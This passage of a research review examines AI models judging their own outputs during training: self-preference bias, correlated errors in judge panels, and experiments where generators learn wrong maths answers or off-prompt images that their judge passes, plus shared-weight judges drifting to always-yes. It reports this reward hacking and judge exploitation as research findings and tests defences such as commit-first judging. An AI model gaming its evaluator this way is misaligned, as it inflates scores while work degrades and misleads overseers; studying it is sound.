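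GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning did not create the link by itself. The same pattern would also be expected if recognition and preference both depended on something simpler, such as length. They present their causal claim as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they did not control for the true quality of the summaries.

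### Bias, better answers and guessing

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and attributed much of stronger models' self-preference to the quality of their answers. Later studies therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. Even then, the judge may only be guessing when it picks its own answer, since a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

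Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from bias. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how often the judge still voted for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, measured again, and counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

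| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Difference after substitution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49% | −18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33% | −5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, everyday requests | 38% | +5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions | 62% | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65% | +23 |

Across all their tests, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The effect disappeared in their repeat of Panickssery's summary task, where GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries. That result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior. The remaining effect was largest in some of the bigger models, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

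*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that each of eight recent models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all the answers with the authorship hidden. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places above the mean rank the other seven gave them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was almost three places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the others also ranked it first overall, and its bias by this measure was just under one place.

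This design holds the answer fixed, so a model isn't counted as biased merely because it writes well. It can't show which judge is right, though, and the physicians' review is still incomplete. A model may write answers that fit its own idea of a good answer, then judge them by the same idea. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) includes human ratings of feedback written by teaching assistants and by a language model. The model rated its own feedback higher than people did and the assistants' feedback lower.

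### Recognition or style

When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by about a tenth of a place. Explicit recognition therefore can't be the main cause there, and they suggest shared style, formatting or habits of reasoning instead.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same fixed list of 200. The models then marked one another's choices out of seven. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, against 10% by chance. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the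 same marks. With labels, the same choices scored 0.43 points higher when described as "your own selection" than when credited to another language model, regardless of which model had made them.

Chae and colleagues see this as support for a broad form of the recognition hypothesis, in which a judge favours any text it identifies as its own. The finding also fits Ansari's result, if models mainly favour a way of writing and a label adds a smaller bias. Khullar and colleagues report that statements about authorship had little effect, but the average ratings in their study still varied by up to about half a point out of ten, close to Chae's figure.

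If style is the main cause of the bias, a separate judge from the same developer may share it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels in which no judge grades its own output, because earlier work had found judges favoring output from their whole model family.

The bias's effect on self-play training depends on whether the model favors answers because it wrote them or because of their style. When a self-rewarding model compares only its own answers, a fixed bonus for authorship cancels out. A preference for a style still affects the comparison, because some answers show more of that style than others.

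## A maths solver that marks its own answers

A school maths problem has one right answer, so it is easier to prove that a judge has passed bad work in maths than in essays, where judging is partly a matter of taste. Zhou's experiment, the earlier example of judge exploitation, uses such problems to measure how many wrong answers a model accepts when it marks its own work.

### A hidden answer key

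The main runs used Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. A frozen copy of the model marked every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a correct solution, and 0.5 or more counted as a pass. Zhou then paired an answer that passed with one that failed on the same question, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

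Meanwhile, a program compared the model's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions with the dataset's answers. Neither role saw the results, and they had no effect on training. Zhou calls this a hidden-anchor audit. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were right stayed near 0.20. These figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

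An accuracy of 0.20 is very low for this model, which gets 93% of the same problems right when it can reason first. Zhou had switched off its reasoning mode and required a short reply in a fixed format, with a final answer and a trace of the working. The generator made far more mistakes than it would have with reasoning on, so there were many wrong answers that the judge could mark as correct.

The same thing happened at every model size Zhou tried. These results are also three-seed averages, but on a slightly easier subset of 128 test questions.

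| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | False-positive rate before | Pass rate after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 15.9% |
| 4B | 30.5% | 65.2% | 90.9% | 29.9% |
| 8B | 32.0% | 44.1% | 95.1% | 33.1% |
| 14B | 42.2% | 60.8% | 92.2% | 39.1% |

The 8B judge was the strictest at the start but ended with the highest pass rate. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how reliable it will remain once a generator trains against it.

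### What a pass rate is made of

A judge can pass right answers and wrong ones, so its pass rate has two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

After training, the 4B model had an accuracy of 0.299 on the 128-question subset, with a false-positive rate of 0.89 and a pass rate of 0.909. These figures imply that the judge passed about 95% of right answers (the true-positive rate). Right answers therefore contributed about 0.28 to the pass rate (0.299 × 0.95) and wrong answers about 0.62 (0.701 × 0.89), so more than two-thirds of the answers that passed were wrong.

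The formula also gives a minimum false-positive rate when only the pass rate and accuracy are known. On the full test set, 0.20 of the answers were right, so right answers could contribute at most 0.20 to the pass rate. Wrong answers must have contributed at least 0.52 before training and 0.74 afterwards. Wrong answers made up 0.80 of the total, so the judge passed at least 65% of them before training and at least 92.5% afterwards.

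Zhou also shows that the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy. This bound is true by arithmetic, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It still shows where pass rates have room to inflate. The summary-writing models of Africa and Ting came close to the limit, with rewards near 1.0 and measured accuracy of about 0.05. If Zhou's generator had been allowed to reason and had reached 93% accuracy, the gap could not have exceeded seven percentage points.

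When the solver's accuracy is high, a small gap is weak evidence that the judge is reliable. At 95% accuracy, a judge that passes every answer produces a gap of only five points, even though its false-positive rate is 100%.

### Other judges accept the same errors

Other judges also accepted most of the generator's new mistakes, which suggests that it had not only learned the quirks of one network. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, accepted 77% of them. Zhou also formed a panel from three families, Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which passed an answer only if all three judges did. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. The 55% figure is more widely quoted, but it comes from the run most favourable to the panel.

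In that run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57% of the wrong answers, and adding the other two judges made almost no difference. The panel unanimously passed 581 wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have passed about 497, or 47% of the wrong answers. Correlated errors made the panel worse, but most of the failure came from each judge being too lenient.

Many of these errors were also new. After training, all three judges accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the answer before training.

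Zhou next tried other judges during training. With a Llama judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy still averaged 0.40, smaller than with the model's own judge but far from safe. Using the whole panel as the reward did more harm. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, compared with 65% for a model trained against its own judge. The generator had learned to make mistakes that convince judges in general, including Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward but went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. Accuracy did not change.

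Zhou explains that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, and the generator learns to make its answers look more plausible. Suppose that, for wrong answers of a given plausibility, each of three judges has a 70% chance of passing one, independently of the others. All three then pass it 34% of the time. If the generator raises plausibility until each judge has a 95% chance of passing a wrong answer, all three pass it 86% of the time. Requiring all three to agree lowers the rate at which wrong answers pass at any given moment, but doesn't stop that rate from rising.

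The same argument applies to averages, majority votes and any other rule under which a more favourable verdict from one judge can't make the panel's verdict less favourable. It assumes that every judge follows the same signal and that the generator can keep pushing that signal up. A judge that checked the arithmetic instead would break the first assumption, and one such judge would be enough if the panel had to be unanimous.

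### How alike are models' errors?

Zhou's judges were fairly small, but larger surveys also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across developers. This last finding could partly be because an accurate model's remaining errors are probably concentrated on questions with one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

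Majority voting can't fix errors that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

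Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. However, the estimate was about the same on a task where models compared pairs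 of answers.

Choosing judges from different families seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. If two judges have false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For example, if two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's false-positive rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

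Gorbett's group tested 15 open models on fixed sets of true and false claims. Many of the tests used probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second judge seems to help more than choosing one from another company.

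Some shared errors are detectable without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. If a judge were trained to be consistent, more of its errors would be of this undetectable kind.

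### When does another family help?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) view judges from other families more favourably in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, using each as both solver and verifier. They define a verifier's gain as its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. This is how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The pass-rate formula gives precision as accuracy × true-positive rate, divided by the pass rate. For Zhou's 4B model after training, that is 0.28 / 0.91, or about 31%, barely above the model's accuracy of 30%, so by this measure its judge had become almost useless.

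Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using verifiers from other model families. A verifier accepted wrong solutions more often the more its own solutions resembled the solver's. Extra reasoning training made the Qwen models much better solvers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking.

Reasoning models could show this pattern without favouring themselves. They often check their work as they write. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes left in a solution are ones the model already failed to notice, so a second check by the same model should find few of them.

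The setting may explain much of the disagreement with Gorbett's group, which used claims that none of the judges had written. A solver's own mistakes are more likely to match the blind spots of a similar judge. Of the three studies, only Zhou's adds the pressure of training the generator on the verdicts. A judge from another family can start with an advantage and still lose most of it. This fits Zhou's training runs, where the gap was smaller with a Llama judge than with self-judging but did not disappear.

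### Making the judge answer first

Even when Zhou told the judge to work out each problem independently and reject any answer it was unsure of, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions.

The remedy that worked changes the judge's procedure as well as its instruction. The judge reads the question and the generator's answer, then must write its own answer before comparing the two. It can pass the generator's answer only if they match. With this rule, called commit-first judging, the false-positive rate on the 128 questions fell to 1.2%. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. A Llama judge also improved with this rule, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers on average over three seeds.

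In a stricter version, the judge never sees the candidate. It solves the problem itself, and a program checks whether the two answers match. On the full test set, this method accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after self-play had made the generator more convincing.

Zhou then used the stricter version as the training reward. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The pass rate was no longer inflated, but the generator's accuracy didn't improve either. Zhou also reports no improvement in a control that used the true answers, so the judge wasn't what prevented it. Training lasted only two rounds of 128 questions, so the experiment can't show whether a better judge would have produced more learning over a longer run.

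The matching rule works because the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on the questions where the candidate is wrong. Zhou gives this limit as 1 − solve accuracy, which is 0.07 for a judge that solves 93% of problems. The observed rate was lower because two wrong answers to a word problem usually differ. The judge's answer must also be independent of the candidate. Otherwise the judge might copy the candidate, which would lower its accuracy.

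This limit has an important weakness because the relevant figure is the judge's accuracy on the questions the generator got wrong, which may be harder than average. In Zhou's experiment the difference is small. The generator failed on 80% of questions, so even if all of the judge's errors were on those questions, it would get only about 9% of them wrong. But if a generator and a judge are each right 95% of the time, and both give the same wrong answers to the remaining 5% of questions, the judge accepts every wrong answer the generator produces. This shared blind spot is most likely when the two roles have the same weights and the same opportunity to reason.

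### A judge with more room to think

In the main experiment, the generator had to answer without reasoning and was right about 20% of the time. The judge had the same weights but not the same restriction, and it solved 93% of the problems, so in effect a strong model was marking a weak one. If the judge had been as restricted as the generator, its accuracy would also have been about 20%, and the limit on false positives would have been about 80%, which is hardly any protection.

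The comparison with the ordinary judge is also uneven. That judge could write no more than 256 tokens (pieces of words), and its reply format put the score before the explanation, so if it followed the format, it gave its score before writing any working. Zhou attributes the drop from 71.9% to 1.2% to the candidate no longer anchoring the judge, but letting the judge work through the problem probably caused some of it.

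Zhou's experiment on programming is a more even test, because the generator and the judges could all reason at length. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected the one it rated highest. No weights changed. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

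Committing to its own solution first made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, increasing its gap from 0.59 to 0.64. Most of its solutions were wrong, so comparing the candidate with them didn't help. The gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, and a 14B judge did no better. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge can't just check whether they match. The near-perfect results in maths depended on both a capable judge and answers that a program could compare.

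Other work also finds that marking depends on whether the judge can answer the question correctly. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), models wrote their own answers and used them as references when marking. Their marking improved on questions they had answered correctly and got worse on those they had answered wrongly. A reply to Zhou, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), makes this point in its title.

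Kim and colleagues' results suggest how these errors would affect a comparison between models. They used one model's answers as the answer key for others, as blind solving does. The judge gave weaker models scores that were too high, especially if they came from its own developer, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. It also scored better models too low, because it rejected their correct answers when its own answer was wrong. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, so two models make the same mistake much more often than on GSM8K.

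### Runs without inflation

Training a model against its own judgments doesn't always inflate its marks. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B in both roles, using five seeds and 256 test questions. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82%, and the answers became much longer. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly and none of these increases appeared.

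The two clean runs might have inflated later, since training lasted only two rounds. They still show that a single successful run is weak evidence that a self-judging scheme is safe. Zhou also ran three of the seeds with rewards from a blind-solving judge, Qwen3-4B with reasoning enabled, so the reward no longer came from the model being trained. All three runs stayed clean, including two whose seeds had inflated under Gemma's own judging.

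RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward), a method from 2025, had more success with a model as its own judge. In one test, Qwen 2.5 7B solved Countdown puzzles, in which a given set of numbers must be combined to reach a target. The developers tried four judging prompts, from simple to very explicit. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under every prompt. Under three of them, the generator eventually found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the self-awarded marks rose above the true score. Under the most explicit prompt, training worked about as well as it did with a formal checker, and both improved performance by roughly 20%.

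Countdown suits self-judging because checking a proposed sum is much easier than finding one, whereas checking an answer to a word problem often means solving it again. Lu's group likewise found that verification helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, though most of the gains came from checks by other models.

RLSR also worked on calculus problems with a less reliable judge. The judge misjudged about 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model still improved. If the generator is right about half the time, about 90% of the answers such a judge passes will be right. In Zhou's trained 4B model, only about 30% of the passed answers were right. Noise in the verdicts matters much less than whether most of the reward still goes to correct work. RLSR's false-positive rate rose gradually during training, so longer runs might have ended differently. Its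 best calculus result, an average score of 67% on a university integration contest, came from using GPT-4o to judge a different model, so it didn't involve self-judging.

The wording of the prompt also mattered in Zhou's programming experiment. With strict instructions, a Llama judge's pass rate for the selected programs was 11 points below their true success rate. With more lenient instructions, its pass rate for the same programs was 72 points above the true rate. A developer can look for wording between these extremes, but needs a way to tell when the judge is wrong. RLSR revised its Countdown prompt to reduce false positives, which it counted with a formal checker. The checker was not part of the reward, but it distinguished the prompt that worked from the three that failed.

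## Checklist grading and image generation: when training changes the judge too

Zhou kept the maths judge frozen, so the generator could raise its marks only by producing more wrong answers that the judge would accept. When the judge shares the generator's weights, training can also raise the marks by changing the judge.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model writes the answer y, and let r_θ(y) be the probability that the same model, acting as judge, accepts it. The expected reward J is the sum of π_θ(y) · r_θ(y) over all possible answers. Both factors depend on the weights θ, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

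∇J = Σ r_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇r_θ(y).

The generator term contains ∇π_θ and shifts probability towards answers that the judge accepts. The judge term contains ∇r_θ and makes the judge more likely to accept whatever the model already writes, good or bad.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The model writes the good one with probability 0.2 and the bad one with probability 0.8, and the judge accepts them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. If the model learns to write the good answer with probability 0.8, the reward rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the model's answer probabilities stay the same but the judge learns to accept the bad answer with probability 0.9 too, the reward rises to 0.90 with no improvement in the answers.

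Here, a small increase in leniency also raises the reward more than a small improvement in the answers. Accepting bad answers one percentage point more often adds 0.8 points to the reward, because 80% of the answers are bad, and it would add more with a weaker generator. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad answer to the good one adds only 0.5 points, because the good answer is accepted 50 percentage points more often.

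A lenient judge also gives the generator less to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judges' errors in reinforcement learning, shows that the signal in group-relative training is proportional to the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In the example, this difference starts at 0.5 and is zero once the judge accepts both answers equally often.

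Whether the judge term is harmful depends on the reward. *REAL* (2026) derives the same two terms for a model that learns to grade text, where the reward depends on how close the model's grade is to a known correct one, and there the judge term makes the grades more accurate. In a self-judging loop, the reward contains no correct grade, so the term pushes the model towards more generous grades.

### A checklist in place of one verdict

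In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the AI company Cohere, using requests with several requirements. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, first turned each training prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" becomes three questions. The judge answers each question separately, and a response that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3.

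All of the roughly 56,000 training prompts had requirements that a simple program could check, such as length, layout or the use of certain words. The researchers kept these checks out of the reward in their main experiments, but could use them to see how good the judges were. They measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with the same kinds of requirements.

The checklist makes the judge's noise less damaging. If its errors on K questions are independent, they partly cancel out, and the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K). The drawback is that incomplete answers earn some reward. Dash and colleagues tested this trade-off with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as a separate judge. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by only 0.14 when it gave one verdict on the whole response, but by 0.59 when it judged single requirements. Some of the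 whole-response "errors" were reasonable, because the judge also considered meaning, which the program ignored, such as whether *1984* counts as science fiction.

With this separate judge, the checklist raised the IFEval score of Cohere's Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 73.9% to 84.2%. Whole-response verdicts raised it to 80.8%. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, whole-response verdicts did slightly better than the checklist. Breaking a task into questions seems to help mainly when the judge is weak, as it usually is when a small model judges itself.

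### The judge that says yes

Dash and colleagues then removed the separate judge and let Command R7B answer the checklist questions about its own responses. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. They call the cause always-yes collapse, in which the judge starts answering yes to almost every question about almost every response, so the reward rises while the responses get worse.

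The paper describes the falling score as "consistent with" this collapse, but doesn't report how often the judge said yes. A judge that always says yes also can't explain the whole fall, because a generator learns nothing when every response gets the same mark, and would stay roughly as it was. The damage more likely happened earlier, while the judge was becoming more lenient toward some bad responses than others. Changes to the judge could also have harmed the generator directly, since the two share weights. These runs left out GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing kept the model close to it.

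Another run serves as an approximate control. When the starting model served as a separate judge, Command R7B scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score. That judge was too weak to improve the generator, but it did no visible harm. The comparison is rough because the two runs differ in length, but it suggests that sharing weights caused much of the damage.

### Keeping a shared judge strict

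Soft-SVeRL adds four safeguards. The judge answers each question several times, and the share of yes votes decides whether the item passes. The model also trains as a judge on labelled examples, earning a reward when its verdict matches the label. It trains on replayed examples too, which are its own recent responses labelled by its own votes. At least 75% yes votes counts as a pass, at most 37.5% counts as a fail, and the model doesn't train on anything in between. Finally, a penalty discourages yes votes on responses that failed some part of their checklist.

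The penalty comes from asking how a judge should change to produce a better generator. Suppose that, as in SPIN, the generator is the best possible one for a given judge under a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Let R be the judge's score and β the strength of that penalty. To make this generator write known good answers more often, the judge's weights should move in the direction

(1/β) × (average of ∇R over good answers − average of ∇R over the generator's own answers).

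The judge should therefore raise its scores for good answers and lower them for the generator's current answers. In the naive loop, the judge term of the gradient instead raises the scores of the generator's own answers. Soft-SVeRL's penalty lowers these scores, but only for failed responses, because lowering every score would also penalize successful ones.

This selection still includes some correct verdicts. If a response has exactly three bullet points but contains the word "travel", "yes" is the correct answer to the question about bullet points, but the penalty still discourages it. That may be why a strong penalty did worse than a weak one.

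| Training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.0% |

The differences between rows are small. One percentage point on IFEval is only about five prompts, so the order of the last few rows could easily be due to chance. All four trained models had labelled examples, so their scores can't show whether the other safeguards would work without those examples. These runs lasted 100 steps, compared with 400 for the naive run, so we don't know whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or delay it.

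The best self-judging run gained only about 3 points, while the run with the separate 20-billion-parameter judge had gained 8.5 points by step 200. The safeguards made self-judging safe enough for a short run, but using a stronger judge improved the score much more.

### A referee with its own training data

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also puts one model in both roles, called player and referee, and the model improved. For each open-ended request, the player writes eight answers. The referee reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on a set of mathematics benchmarks. With a separately trained reward model in place of the referee, it scored 42.2 and 32.7.

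In the same training run, the referee also learns from five public preference datasets, in which people or other models have already ranked several answers to a question. It scores those answers and receives a reward equal to Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Three answers make three pairs, so a referee that orders two pairs correctly and one wrongly receives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Tied pairs count as zero, so giving every answer the same high score earns no reward. The run also includes mathematics and programming problems with checkable solutions. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on data whose answers come from outside it, and then self-judging begins.

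Lu, Wang and colleagues also trained a model without the preference data, and its referee scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, not far above the untrained model's 57.2. With preference data but no reasoning problems, it scored 84.7. They conclude that a base model can't build a reliable judge from its own scores alone. They don't report the quality of the answers in the run without preference data, so the results are evidence of a poor referee but not of a collapse like Cohere's.

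They also say that the player and referee improve each other, but the evidence for that is weaker. The referee score they highlight, 85.2, came from a run with no self-judged requests. Self-judging did help the player. Without it, the AlpacaEval score was 31.4, ten points below the untrained model's. So the experiment shows that a referee trained on outside rankings can usefully guide the player, but not that judging its own answers makes it a better referee.

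Labels from outside the judge probably explain other successes too. The separate judge in *J-Zero*, which trains on labels fixed by construction, improved slightly on a standard test during training, from 92.6% to 93.9%. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compares pairs of its own solutions only after both have passed the software's tests, so a bad verdict can reward a clumsy way of working but not a patch that fails the tests. The agent's agreement with an outside judge fell somewhat at later checkpoints, but its performance kept improving.

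### One network that draws and marks

None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharing weights. That takes two runs that differ only in whether the judge is updated with the generator or stays fixed. Stranges and Yang (2026) made this comparison in *What Is Missing*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The judge wrote down what each answer lacked, and the answer's reward was its similarity to this critique. The trained model beat the untrained one in 52.0% of comparisons when it was trained with a fixed judge, 51.3% with an updated judge and 49.9% with a judge that gave random marks. With 1,000 prompts, these differences could all be due to chance. Training had so little effect that the experiment couldn't have detected much harm from updating the judge.

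The clearest comparison comes from image generation. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) used Scale-RAE, a model of about 4 billion parameters that can both generate images and answer questions about them. It works on latents, compressed numerical descriptions that a decoder can turn into pictures, so it can score an image without decoding it.

The 2×2 design varies the kind of judge and whether training changes the judge's weights. The semantic judge is asked whether a latent matches a prompt, and its score is how strongly the model favours the word "Yes". The denoising judge adds noise to the latent and scores how well the model can remove it, which is a weak measure of whether the image fits the prompt. In all four conditions, training changes the same adapters (small sets of weights added to a fixed base model), so the generator can learn equally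 freely in each. A shared judge uses the base model with the current adapter, and a frozen judge uses the base model alone.

Each condition had five runs of 2,000 steps, with twelve images per step. The starting model scored 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Judge | Weights | Change in GenEval score | Variety of images (start = 1) |
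|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

Under the semantic judges, the model's own scores rose while its images fitted the prompts less well, though they still looked normal. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Three people compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. When they had a preference, they judged the starting model more faithful to the prompt than the frozen-judge model 68% of the time, and more faithful than the shared-judge model 74% of the time. They saw no clear difference in visual quality. The denoising judges made the images less varied but hardly changed the GenEval score, so a model that rewards itself doesn't always become less faithful to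 prompts.

Most of the GenEval loss happened even with a frozen judge, so judge exploitation accounts for more of it than judge drift does. Sharing weights had a much larger effect on how misleading the scores were, which Chen and Pan measured as the rise in the model's own score minus the change in an outside score, both in standard units. The outside score averaged the scores of three models trained on human preferences between images. The median gap was 2.3 with the frozen judge and 6.2 with the shared one, and every shared run had a larger gap than every frozen run. If sharing made no difference, the chance of this separation would be 1 in 252.

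To test the judge itself, they prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one latent that fitted and one that didn't. The judge's initial AUC was 0.812, meaning that it scored the good latent higher in 81.2% of random good–bad pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the test changed. The shared judge fell to 0.630, more than half of the way to guessing. It did worst on near misses, where a reliable judge matters most for the generator.

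### Why blocking the gradient is not enough

In Chen and Pan's experiments, the shared judge lost more than half of its ranking ability even though every condition used a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient is an easy way to remove the judge term from the two-term gradient. It treats each score as a constant, so the update has no term that raises scores by altering the judge.

The generator term alone changes the shared adapter weights, φ. Each update changes φ to make high-scoring images more probable. The judge computes its next scores using the base model plus the new φ, so the judge has changed too, although the update was not designed to change it. A stop-gradient determines which computations contribute gradients to the update, but any change to φ affects both roles.

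Such side effects aren't necessarily harmful, but nothing in the training prevents them from damaging the judge's ability to rank images. A judge that adds one point to every score still ranks images as well as before, so the test on fixed pairs is more informative than the scores themselves. It is less certain why the side effects would favour the model's own images. Perhaps making an image more likely for a given prompt also strengthens the association that the judge scores as a match. Soft-SVeRL trains with GRPO, which normally treats rewards as plain numbers, so its judge may have drifted indirectly too.

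### A frozen judge goes stale

Freezing the judge stops the drift, but the judge's scores become less reliable as the generator's images change. At the start of training, the frozen semantic judge ranked images much as the outside scorers did, with a rank correlation of 0.76. By the end, the correlation on the model's current images was 0.18.

*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that reason about pictures. Its judge is a frozen copy of the model, and using the judge's raw scores as the reward made the model settle too early on whatever the judge scored highly. The method therefore bases the reward on agreement among the model's own answers and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it within limits.

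But a fall in correlation can overstate the problem. If training removes the failures that a judge spots well, the remaining images are harder to rank, and agreement falls even if the judge is as useful as before. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns against replacing a judge on this evidence alone and recommends testing it on a reference set that still contains failures. In the image experiment, the outside scores and GenEval also fell, so the exploitation was real, but the figure of 0.18 may make the judge look worse than it was.

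Over five rounds of training, Chen and Pan tried to fix a stale judge by retraining it between rounds on the generator's current images. They used labels from the judge itself and froze it again after each update. Its agreement with the outside scorers recovered after each update and then decayed. The recoveries shrank, from a peak of 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

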